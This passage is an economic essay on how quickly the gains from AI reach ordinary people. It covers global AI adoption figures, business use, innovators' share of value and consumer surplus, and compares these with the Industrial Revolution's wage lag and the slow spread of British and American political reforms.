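AI has reached people much faster. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, more than 1.2 billion people used it in less than three years, which is faster adoption than the internet's. One reason is that a new user needs only a phone or computer and an internet connection, and the slow work of building those networks and spreading those devices had already been paid for. The owners of the data centres pay for the new machines.

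Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft bases the estimate on anonymous data from its own software, then adjusts for its market share and internet access in each country. The latest edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Second-quarter 2026 figures come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). In the table, "North" means the richer countries that Microsoft calls the Global North, and "South" means the rest.

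| Period | World | North | South | Gap in points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between the North and the South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft warns, but the ratio has hardly changed, as one would expect if both regions were growing at a similar rate from different starting points. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's present level in about four years, a short lag by the standards of the past two centuries.

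Much of the difference seems to come from internet access, which about 90% of people have in the North and 66% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter rates by these figures gives AI use of about 31% among internet users in the North and 23% in the South, and reduces the North's lead from 79% to 30%. Many of these places are still waiting to be connected, as farms were in 1935. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak electricity supply, skills, management and institutions as obstacles. The bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends cheap "small AI" that works through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. This could bring people advice on crops or illness long before they get a good connection, though it would not give them the most capable models.

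Other obstacles, such as a model's poor grasp of the local language, can disappear quickly. Microsoft reports that AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean. In the second quarter of 2026 it rose again, from 37.1% to 40.6%. Use in Thailand is much lower, at 13.4%, according to a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9.

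AI use doesn't closely follow ownership of compute. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, ranked only 21st in the second quarter, with 33.0% of working-age people using AI. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%. Adoption is also uneven across states and counties within the United States, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*.

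If the global share of working-age people who use AI keeps rising by one percentage point a quarter, it will reach half by about 2034. That could easily happen sooner, because many technologies spread fastest midway through their adoption. But Microsoft's measure counts someone who asks one question in three months the same as someone who works with AI all day. It shows how many people use AI but little about how much they use it, and the large historical gaps are in how much people use a technology.

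### Use by businesses

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI very little or not at all. They judged that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and attributed the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to earlier causes. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

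In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Many companies may be like the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. A claims department can give everyone an AI assistant that drafts letters in a minute, but customers will wait nearly as long as before if each letter still spends four days in a manager's queue. To gain more, the company has to decide which letters need a manager's approval and who is responsible when a letter is wrong.

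Profit is an imperfect measure of success. If competition forces a company to pass all its savings on to customers, which most people would want, its profit doesn't change. A flat 37% could therefore come from slow reorganisation, from AI that helps less than its buyers hoped, or from savings that have already gone to customers. The last is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the effect on national productivity is small.

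Software development has changed fastest. Programmers could change their methods quickly because their work was already digital. Microsoft reports that developers and their AI tools uploaded code to the website GitHub 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year before. Proposed changes associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. The number of American software developers grew by about 4% over the year to March. So far, cheaper code seems to have led companies to want more of it. However, the number of uploads is a poor measure of the software's value.

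### How much innovators keep

People gain more from a technology if its owners can't charge much for it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

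Nordhaus worked this out from data on productivity, prices and profits. If innovators kept the benefit of a cheaper method, profits would jump whenever productivity rose. If competition took it away, prices would fall instead, and mostly they did. Nordhaus estimated that an innovator kept about 7% of the gain at first, and that this advantage shrank by about 20% a year as rivals copied or overtook it. Society, meanwhile, keeps the cheaper method for good. With future gains discounted at 9% a year, these figures reproduce the result:

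$$0.07 \times \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.20} \approx 0.022$$

The first number is the share the innovator keeps at the start. The fraction adjusts for how soon the advantage fades.

The same calculation shows how AI could differ. A company that kept half of the gain at first, and whose advantage shrank by only 5% a year, would end up with 32% of the value. Such a high share looks unlikely for the models themselves. If a lab kept all the value of a new model for six months, then nothing once a free model caught up, it would keep only about 4% of the total. Chips may be different, because a rival that copies a design still has to wait for factory capacity. Nvidia's 75% profit margin suggests that its advantage has not faded much yet.

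Nordhaus's average covers many ordinary improvements in industries where competitors could respond, so it may not apply well to a handful of companies with scarce chips and huge fixed costs. Even 2.2% of the gain would be about $730 billion a year if AI doubled an economy of $33 trillion.

Nordhaus's estimate also covers only the *extra* profits from innovating, beyond the ordinary return that owners earn on buildings and machines, and this limitation matters more for the argument about capital. In a fully automated economy, innovators might keep 2% of the value of their inventions while the owners of robots and data centres still received nearly all income. The 2.2% is therefore good evidence that AI labs may find it hard to stay enormously profitable, but it doesn't refute Trammell and Patel.

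### Sharing through prices

Even a monopolist's customers usually get more value than they pay for. Imagine 100 people who value an AI assistant at $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $100 a month, and suppose that serving them costs nothing. A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same price earns most at about $50. At that price, 51 people subscribe and the monopolist takes in $2,550 a month. Together, the subscribers value the service at $1,275 a month more than they pay. The other 49 people go without, although serving them would cost nothing. With enough competition, the price would fall to zero and all 100 people would get a total of $5,050 of benefits a month.

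Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. It could shrink if companies learned to set a separate price for each person. A company that had years of someone's conversations with its assistant might guess quite well what that person would pay, and could then take most of the $5,050.

Many people currently use generative AI for free. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that it had given American consumers a surplus of about $97 billion in 2024. In online experiments, they asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. The average was $98, and about 82 million adults were using it. The total equals about 0.3% of US output, though official output statistics leave most of it out.

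This is a rough estimate, since people tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. A free service can also become expensive once people rely on it. But a free assistant has one clear advantage over a general fall in prices, because a poor person can get as much from it as a rich one. In the country of five households from the beginning, a one-fifth cut in all prices makes everyone 25% better off and leaves inequality unchanged. The cut is worth $5,000 a year to the poorest household, which has $20,000, and $32,500 to the household with $130,000.

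### Cheaper AI and dearer chips

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. A million tokens cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a fall of more than 99%. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today would cost 10 cents in a little over two years.

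Users' bills rarely fall this much, because users move to better models and give them longer tasks. For example, someone who now wants an agent to work all night benefits little from a lower price for GPT-3.5's abilities.

Other prices have gone up. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres has raised the price of inputs such as memory chips. Phones and laptops also use memory, so people who never use AI may be paying part of the cost of building it. Software has become more expensive too, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. These effects have been large enough to raise overall US inflation, but they should ease once chip production catches up.

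Competition from free open models has also had less effect than their quality would suggest. In March 2026, fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI were using an open model, according to polling cited by Carollo and colleagues. Open models have gained a much larger share of use on services that let programmers switch between models easily. These programmers are probably the most price-sensitive customers, and others may follow, but most people still use whatever assistant they know.

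For AI to make other things cheaper, businesses have to save money by using it and pass the savings on to customers. Suppose AI cuts the time an accountant needs for a tax return from four hours to one. The fee falls if clients can compare prices and rival accountants also use AI. If a few firms control the market, or the law requires a licensed person to spend the four hours anyway, clients may pay the same as before. So the price of AI can fall by 99% in two years while the price of a tax return hardly changes.

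### What cheap services leave out

The gains from lower prices are also limited by how much people spend on things that AI can make cheaper. Kishtainy mentions Nordhaus's point that much of the economy is physical, so AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and comfort crying toddlers to take it over completely. Software alone will not manage this, though robots may eventually.

Suppose the median household has an income of $50,000 and spends $17,000 on housing, $10,000 on services that AI can provide and $23,000 on everything else. The numbers are invented, though American households do spend about a third of their budgets on housing. If AI makes the services 90% cheaper, the household saves $9,000. What used to cost $50,000 now costs $41,000, so its income goes 22% further. If the services became free, the figure would rise only to 25%, and further cuts in the cost of providing them,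 however large, would save the household nothing.

Higher rents could cancel most of these savings. If rents rose by half, the household would pay $8,500 more and keep only $500 of its savings. Robots might make building cheaper, but they can't add land in the middle of a popular city, and people with growing incomes from AI would be bidding for it. Rents could also fall, since ordinary houses have poor prospects as investments, but only a very large fall would make up for a lost wage.

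Some things are valuable because few people can have them. AI can't give everyone a place at the most famous university or a house with the best view, even though it can teach anyone mathematics. In Imas's experiment with art prints, people offered much more for a human-made print when it was the only copy, which suggests that buyers will keep competing for rare things. If the rich become much richer, other people will probably be less able to afford these things, even if software is cheap.

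Using a technology does not give people a say in how its owners or the government run things. Britain's first intercity passenger railway opened in 1830. Working people were soon travelling by train in large numbers, but most British men could not vote until more than half a century after the line opened.

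## How long wages lagged behind output in the Industrial Revolution

Cheaper services are of limited help to people whose pay is stagnant, and the best-known case of stagnant pay is early industrial Britain. Friedrich Engels described it in an 1845 book on the English working class, and Allen (2009) named it after him in *Engels’ pause*. Writers on AI often cite the pause as a warning that workers may wait decades for their part of the gains. Historians disagree about how long it lasted, what ended it, and whether labour's share of income fell at all.

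### The standard figures

By Allen's estimates, most of the early growth went to owners, and workers caught up later.

| | 1780–1840 | 1840–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output per worker | 46% | 90% |
| Rise in the average real wage | 12% | 123% |

By 1900 wages had closed most of the gap with output per worker. Output per worker had risen 177% since 1780, and wages 150%. The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when real wages did not grow, although output per worker rose by 0.63% a year. From 1830 to 1860 wages grew by 0.86% a year and output per worker by 1.12%.

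Capital's share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%. Labour's share fell from about 60% to around half and didn't return to 60% until around 1900. By these estimates, wages took about 40 years to start keeping pace with output, and labour took about a century to recover its old share.

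The profit figures are less certain than the wage figures. Allen calculates profits as what remains of national income after wages and land rents, so any error in the other estimates carries over into the profit figures.

### How investment ended the pause

Allen explains the change with a model in which the pause brings about its own end. First, inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine let each worker produce more, but they require mills, machinery and housing for people who move to the new towns. Capital becomes scarce, so its owners earn a higher return on it.

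What happens next depends on who saves. Household budgets from the time suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about 20% of their income and landlords about 14%. National investment therefore depended on how the country divided its income:

$$\frac{\text{investment}}{\text{national income}} = 0.196 \times \text{capital's share} + 0.138 \times \text{land's share}$$

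In 1800 capital received about 26% of national income and land 18%, which gives investment of 7.6% of national income. By 1860 the shares were 47% and 8.5%, which gives investment of 10.4%. The higher profits paid for more mills, houses and railways. Capital per worker grew about 0.4% a year from 1800 to 1830 and about 1.1% a year from 1830 to 1860. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new methods, further progress raised wages about as fast as output.

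An invention can even lower wages at first. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at only about 0.2 in 1810, so firms could hardly replace one with the other. Suppose that capital earns 25% of income and labour 75%, leaving out land, and that a new method lets nine workers do the work of ten.

| | Before | After the invention | After capital has grown by 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
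| Output per worker | 100 | 108 | 111 |
| Wage | 100 | 95 | 111 |
| Total income of capital owners | 100 | 145 | 111 |
| Capital's share of income | 25% | 34% | 25% |

Right after the invention, workers can do more than the existing machines and buildings allow. This in effect creates a surplus of labour, so wages fall by 5% while the owners' income rises by almost half. Once capital has also grown by 11%, everyone's income is 11% higher than before the invention. In Britain, inventions continued, so the country had to keep investing more than before, and capital's share stayed high even after wages had begun to grow.

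Allen fitted the model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, but not to the timing of the changes in between. The simulated wage stagnates, then starts rising at about the right date, and follows the actual wage fairly well until 1913. Without faster technical progress, nothing changes in the simulation, including inequality. If the simulated population doesn't grow, wages don't stagnate, because the country doesn't have to equip and house so many new workers.

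Other historians have blamed bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846. Allen considers them secondary because the model fits without them. That is weak evidence, since two explanations can fit the same few turning points equally well. A more basic problem is that the model had to reproduce a lower labour share in 1860 than in 1770, so it can't help establish whether the share really fell.

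### Better data and a smaller gap

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that wages lagged as far behind output as Allen's figures suggest. Crafts recalculates that output per worker rose 39% between 1780 and 1840 using Allen's method, not 46%, and that real wages rose 18% using Allen's preferred price index, not 12%. On the revised figures, output per worker grew about twice as fast as real wages, rather than almost four times as fast.

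Crafts also repeats the comparison with newer estimates of national output. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real wage (1770 = 100) | Wages behind output by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 4.0% |
| 1810 | 118.7 | 109.6 | 7.7% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 3.7% |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 8.3% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 11.7% |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 3.5% |
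| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 5.7% |

By 1820, after half a century of famous inventions, output per worker had risen 15.9% and real wages 11.6%. Apart from a temporary gap during the Napoleonic Wars, wages fell clearly behind output only after 1820. They had made up most of the difference by 1850, so on these figures the lag lasted about 30 years.

This was still a bad time to be a worker, since real wages rose by only 2% between 1790 and 1820. But there was little to share, because output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year in the 60 years after 1770, a rate that takes about 175 years to double it. The population was also growing three times as fast as it had earlier in the eighteenth century. Crafts calculates that in earlier times the additional people would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was quite a good result.

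The disagreement about labour's share is over which prices to use. Cotton cloth, much of which Britain exported, was getting much cheaper, but workers spent most of their money on other things, such as food and rent. A wage could therefore buy a growing amount of what the country produced without buying much more of what a family needed. Labour's share has to be calculated with wages and output in the same prices. Allen had to use consumer prices for wages because nobody had yet published a suitable price index for output.

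With matching prices, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, while in Allen's estimates it fell to 44.4%. Crafts's figures show the share falling before 1800, from 61.0% in 1770, and dipping again in the 1830s and 1850s, but it was not below its 1800 level in any later year he gives. The share going to profits rose from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but the loss fell on landowners, another rich group, whose share dropped from 21.8% to 8.5%.

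Crafts probably has the better estimate of labour's share, but the question isn't settled, because Allen also calculated the share in each year's prices, which avoids the problem, and still found a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. What wages could buy mattered more to workers than labour's share, and both historians find that real wages lagged behind output.

Britain's output grew slowly during the Industrial Revolution, so the period is a poor guide to the speed of an AI boom. Crafts advises economists to look elsewhere for a precedent for rapid labour-saving progress at workers' expense.

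### Disputed wages and longer working years

Estimates of the wages themselves differ even more.

| Source of the wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Compared with output per worker (up 39%) |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% | Far behind |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% | Well behind |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% | Slightly behind |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% | Ahead |

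If Clark is right, workers gained more than owners over the period as a whole, but they had to wait. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that Clark's series hardly rises until well into the 1810s, and the other series hardly rise until the middle or late 1820s. They find widespread agreement that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. The choice of series moves the start of the recovery by 10 or 15 years, and has a larger effect on how far workers had fallen behind by then.

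Allen replies that Clark improved some parts of the price index and made others worse, and that an index built from the best parts of both is close to Feinstein's. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf.

Historians usually estimate yearly income by multiplying a day's pay by 250 working days, although nobody knows how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, instead collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year and added an estimate for the board and lodging many received. These yearly incomes stay much closer to output per person than the older estimates. Labour's share still dips below 60% in early industrialisation, but it recovers to 65% towards the end.

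Workers probably gave up free time for this. Humphries and Weisdorf compare yearly pay with daily pay and estimate that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. A labourer who goes from 250 days to 300 at the same daily wage earns 20% more a year but no more per hour. The pause was short and mild in yearly income, but longer in what an hour's work could buy.

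### Population growth as the cause

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, accept that wages stagnated in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, but they blame population growth and not the owners of capital. They start from the Black Death of 1348 and the plagues that followed it. By 1450 England had lost half its people and real wages had risen substantially. When the population recovered, wages fell back. In its simplest form, their model is

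$$\log(\text{wage}) = \text{constant} + \log(\text{productivity}) - \alpha \log(\text{population})$$

α measures how important land is in production. If α is one half, 10% more people lower the wage by about 5%, because each person has less land to work with. Rising productivity can make up for this, but it grew by only about 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800, then by 5% a decade after 1810. Coal and steam also made land less important, because the country needed less of it to produce energy. In a fuller version of the model, α falls from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860, so each additional worker lowered wages by less.

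On this account, the pause lasts as long as the number of workers grows faster than land and productivity can support. This account is closer to Allen's than it looks, because the pause also disappears from Allen's simulation when the population stops growing. In both models there are too many workers for a scarce resource. That resource is capital in Allen's model, which savings can increase, and land in this one, which they can't.

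Few rich countries now have fast-growing populations, but an AI system that can do the work of a million people resembles a million new workers who don't need food or housing. In Allen's model, an invention also adds to the effective workforce.

### The handloom weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that investment alone makes wages recover. Employers pay according to how much one more worker would add to output, and that amount can fall even while average output per worker rises. A mill full of automatic machines with a single attendant has very high output per worker, but a second attendant would add almost nothing.

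In their view, workers share in the gains when two conditions hold. Technology has to create new tasks for people, or make other industries grow enough to hire those it displaces. Workers also need enough power to claim their share, and most British workers at the time had neither the vote nor a legal right to bargain together.

The first round of automation in cotton destroyed hand-spinning work but created better-paid work in weaving. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. The flood of cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, who still worked at home on handlooms, and many former spinners took up the trade. Between 1780 and 1800, a weaver could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

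Then machines took over weaving too. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s a power loom was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom. A weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. A week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

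Some of this evidence comes from a parliamentary inquiry that the weavers had asked for, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But local officials and other observers, some of them hostile to the weavers, reported the same collapse.

The number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, even as their pay fell. Some preferred poverty at home to the discipline of a factory. Most had few alternatives, because power-loom weaving employed only 11,000 people in 1820 and no other industry in the area was booming. The number of handloom weavers was still above 200,000 in 1833, then fell to 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. The trade never recovered, and a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have spent an entire working life in its decline.

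People who worked with the new machines also waited decades for higher pay. Cotton factory workers earned 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 in 1820, a fall of about 10% after adjusting for prices. Their real pay then rose little until about 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the delay to a lack of new tasks for workers. The railways began to create such tasks in the 1830s, but the tasks became widespread only after about 1850.

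That date may be too late. Crafts reports that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of the total in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, so new kinds of work were already spreading. It is also hard to tell which change ended the pause, because capital, new tasks and workers' power all increased at around the same time.

The weavers' case is good evidence that people in one trade can lose permanently while a country gets richer, and that the trade they move to next may also be automated. It is weaker evidence about bargaining power, because weaving was so easy to learn that even a legal union would have struggled to protect weavers' pay against a machine several times as fast.

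### When more capital stops helping

In Allen's account, the owners ended the pause by reinvesting their profits. This works only while capital and labour are gross complements. If AI turns them into gross substitutes, workers could still get richer, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, but each round of investment would make wages fall further behind output, so they would never keep pace with it.

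The low elasticity in industrial Britain had causes that may not apply to AI. Allen points out that much of the investment went into housing and other building for growing towns, and each worker needed a nearly fixed amount of it. In many trades, nobody had yet invented a machine that could do the job. A data centre needs chips and electricity but very few houses, and it is often built to do work that people do now.

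Where people and machines remain complements, a pause in wage growth from AI could be much shorter than the British one. Britain invested only about a tenth of its national income in machines and cities, and most of that came from the savings of its own capitalists and landlords. AI companies can raise money worldwide and have already committed trillions of dollars.

The new tasks that Acemoglu and Johnson propose would raise wages only if people did them, and a sufficiently capable AI could learn each one soon after it appeared. The economist David Ricardo described the extreme case in an 1821 letter, writing that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labour. Two years earlier he had told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he changed his mind after sitting on a committee that heard about the poverty of the time.

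Today's models can't do all work, so how firms use them still matters. MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* argues that workers are more likely to gain if AI gives them new tasks than if firms use it mainly to replace them.

### Pay in AI-exposed jobs

If a new pause has begun, it should appear first in the pay of people whose work AI already does. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment company Apollo looked for it in official figures for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measured exposure to AI with records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and called a job highly exposed if AI was helping with at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance.

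Edlich and Slok compared how pay changed after 2022 in jobs highly exposed to AI and in other jobs. This removes permanent differences between occupations and anything that affected all of them in a given year. Real wages in the highly exposed jobs fell 6.7 points behind, while employment did not change detectably. The gap is for 2023 to 2025 as a whole, not per year. It was 10.7% in the worst-paid quarter of occupations and too small to detect in the best-paid quarter. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs, which costs workers $28 billion a year.

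The result surprised at least one of its authors. As recently as late May, Slok had published a note claiming there was no evidence of job losses from AI, according to *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The new study is consistent with that note but gives a much less cheerful reason for the stable employment.

Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed. Together they have 5.8 million workers, nearly half of them customer service representatives. The wage comparison weights every occupation equally, so statistical assistants (0.02% of the workforce) count as much as customer service representatives (1.73%). With so few occupations in the group, something unrelated to AI, such as a slump in technology hiring, could move the average.

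The result also depends heavily on the share of a job's tasks that AI must help with for the job to count as highly exposed. With a cutoff of 40%, the gap shrinks to 1.9%. At 60% it is 1.7%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Edlich and Slok describe their main estimate as lying between these two, but it is more than three times as large as either. Seven of the 11 jobs are above the 60% cutoff. If those seven have a gap of under 2%, most of the headline figure must come from the other four: statistical assistants, software testers, financial analysts and database architects.

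The study also has smaller problems. It gives an estimate for blue-collar jobs although none of the 11 is blue-collar, so some of its results must use a different definition of exposure. The records cover only one company's AI, and the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected pay, as Edlich and Slok acknowledge. An occupation's average wage can also fall without anyone taking a pay cut, for example if beginners replace experienced people who leave.

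A gap of about 2% is therefore more believable than one of 6.7%. On a $50,000 salary, a 2% gap would be $1,000 a year. AI may not have caused even that gap, and it isn't clear that people who use AI are losing out. In a survey of 1,005 American workers that Lichtenberg describes, those who embraced AI earned $81,526 on average, while those who resisted it earned $65,645. Most of this difference is probably because managers and other well-paid people adopt AI more readily.

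Employment can hold steady while pay falls sharply. Between 1806 and 1820, the number of handloom weavers grew by 30% while their weekly pay fell by almost 60%, so the number of weavers at work was a poor measure of how the power loom affected them.

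## How long political reform took to spread the gains

Britain's handloom weavers petitioned Parliament for a legal minimum wage in 1807, and the House of Commons turned them down the following year. Few weavers had a vote, so they could not vote out the MPs who refused. A weaver's grandson born in 1835 might have first voted at 33, in the election of 1868, and drawn his first state pension at 73, in 1909. Reforms like these usually need the consent of people who expect to lose from them, so how long they take depends on what leads those people to agree.

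### Why an elite would give up income

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. In their model, a rich minority holds power, and a poor majority can threaten to revolt only occasionally, for example during a slump or after a lost war. The rich have no reason to pay the poor anything until such a crisis forces them to, and the poor know that the payments will stop when it ends.

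Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the poor get 30 and the rich 70. A revolt would permanently halve output and give the poor the remaining 50, so they need 20 more a year to stay quiet. The rich offer them 20, but will pay it only when revolt threatens, one year in four. The poor would then average 35 a year, so they would do better to revolt. A bigger offer wouldn't be enough, because to average 20 a year the rich would have to pay 80 in each dangerous year, and they have only 70.

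If the rich give the poor the vote instead, the majority can set a transfer of 20 every year, including years with no threat of revolt. The poor then have 50, as much as they could win by fighting, and the rich keep 50, whereas a revolt would leave them with nothing. Extending the vote costs the rich four times as much on average as the crisis payments would have, but the poor believe the transfers will continue.

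Leaving interest aside, temporary payments keep the peace only if

$$30 + qT \ge 50$$

where *q* is the share of years in which revolt threatens and *T* is the payment in each of those years. *T* has a ceiling, because the rich move their assets out of reach when taxes get too high. If the ceiling is 25, temporary payments work only when revolt threatens in at least four years out of five.

This leads to the odd prediction that workers who are *always* well organised are less likely to get the vote, because the rich will have to keep paying them anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck decades before it became a full democracy. High inequality should make the vote more likely, because the poor have more to gain from revolt and are harder to buy off. From 1949, when both governments feared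 communism, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Both then stayed fairly equal and became democracies only much later.

The British record fits the theory quite well. Riots swept the countryside in 1830, and the next year the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced the first reform bill. He opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The second Reform Act, in 1867, followed an economic slump and riots in London's Hyde Park. In Germany and Sweden, full democracy came with the mutinies and mass protests at the end of the First World War.

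A rival explanation is that politicians extended the vote to win the new voters' gratitude. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, then passed a more radical one himself. But his Act enlarged the electorate by 145% in the boroughs, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where they were strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform was inevitable and fought over its terms. That seems plausible, though Disraeli may still have hoped to win votes and misjudged how the new voters would respond.

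It is harder to accept the model's assumptions that revolts always succeed, that everyone joins them, and that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. France's Second Republic introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and fell to a coup in 1851. Giving people the vote is a stronger commitment than giving them cash, but elites have taken it back. The mechanism also requires a majority that can do real damage, and people might lose that power if owners stopped needing them as workers and soldiers.

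### Britain, 1824 to 1918

Steam power can be dated from James Watt's patent of 1769 or from about 1830, when it began to raise national productivity noticeably. The table counts the years to each reform from both dates.

| Reform | Year | Years after 1769 | Years after 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament repeals the ban on trade unions | 1824 | 55 | 6 before |
| First Reform Act, mainly for the middle class | 1832 | 63 | 2 |
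| First factory law with paid inspectors | 1833 | 64 | 3 |
| Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | 1847 | 78 | 17 |
| Second Reform Act, for many urban workers | 1867 | 98 | 37 |
| Trade unions gain full legal status | 1871 | 102 | 41 |
| Third Reform Act, for many rural workers | 1884 | 115 | 54 |
| Old-age pensions | 1908 | 139 | 78 |
| Sickness and unemployment insurance | 1911 | 142 | 81 |
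| Vote for all men over 21 and most women over 30 | 1918 | 149 | 88 |

The reforms that cost the state little came early. After 1832 only 813,000 people, about one in thirty, could vote, yet they elected the parliaments that passed the factory laws. Divisions within the elite helped. Many landowners who supported shorter hours owned no mills, and some resented the mill owners for campaigning to let in cheap foreign grain. Workers without votes can therefore gain something when rich groups oppose each other.

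Reforms that redistributed money took much longer, even after workers could vote. Workers were a majority of voters in every urban constituency from 1867, but the first state pensions came 41 years later. These paid up to five shillings a week to people over 70 with low incomes, and many workers died before reaching that age.

The new voters did get schools in the meantime. Parliament committed itself in 1870 to education for every child, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% that year to 100% in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson also point out that taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but the First World War probably accounts for a good part of that increase.

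Part of the delay came from institutions voters did not control. In 1909 the government proposed a budget that raised taxes on large incomes and on land, partly to pay for the pensions, and the unelected House of Lords rejected it. The government needed a general election to get the budget through and a second one before it could take away the Lords' power to block such bills, in 1911.

### The United States, 1887 to 1944

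American workers had less need to fight for the vote, because most white men had it well before the Gilded Age, the last decades of the nineteenth century, when the owners of railways, steelworks and oil refineries built enormous fortunes. The United States still took about as long as Britain to share the gains through taxes and benefits. The table shows the number of years from the first transcontinental railway, completed in 1869, and from Edison's New York power station, opened in 1882.

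| Reform | Year | Years after 1869 | Years after 1882 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulation of railways | 1887 | 18 | 5 |
| Constitutional amendment allowing a federal income tax | 1913 | 44 | 31 |
| Social Security, and a protected right to join a union | 1935 | 66 | 53 |
| Federal minimum wage | 1938 | 69 | 56 |
| Top income tax rate reaches 94% | 1944 | 75 | 62 |

Courts could delay reform as effectively as the Lords. Congress passed a tax on high incomes in 1894, and the Supreme Court struck it down a year later. Supporters then needed 18 years to amend the Constitution to allow it. The reforms of the 1930s left out farm workers and domestic servants, which excluded most Black workers in the South. Most Black southerners could not vote until 1965.

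These gaps are a poor measure of how long a technology takes to produce a reform. Electric motors did not provide half of American factory power until around 1920, and counting from then cuts the wait for Social Security from 53 years to 15. The Great Depression probably affected the date more than electricity did. Another part of the old delay is unlikely to recur, because nineteenth-century governments had neither a large income tax nor offices that could pay millions of pensioners, and most rich countries now have both.

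### War and taxes on the rich

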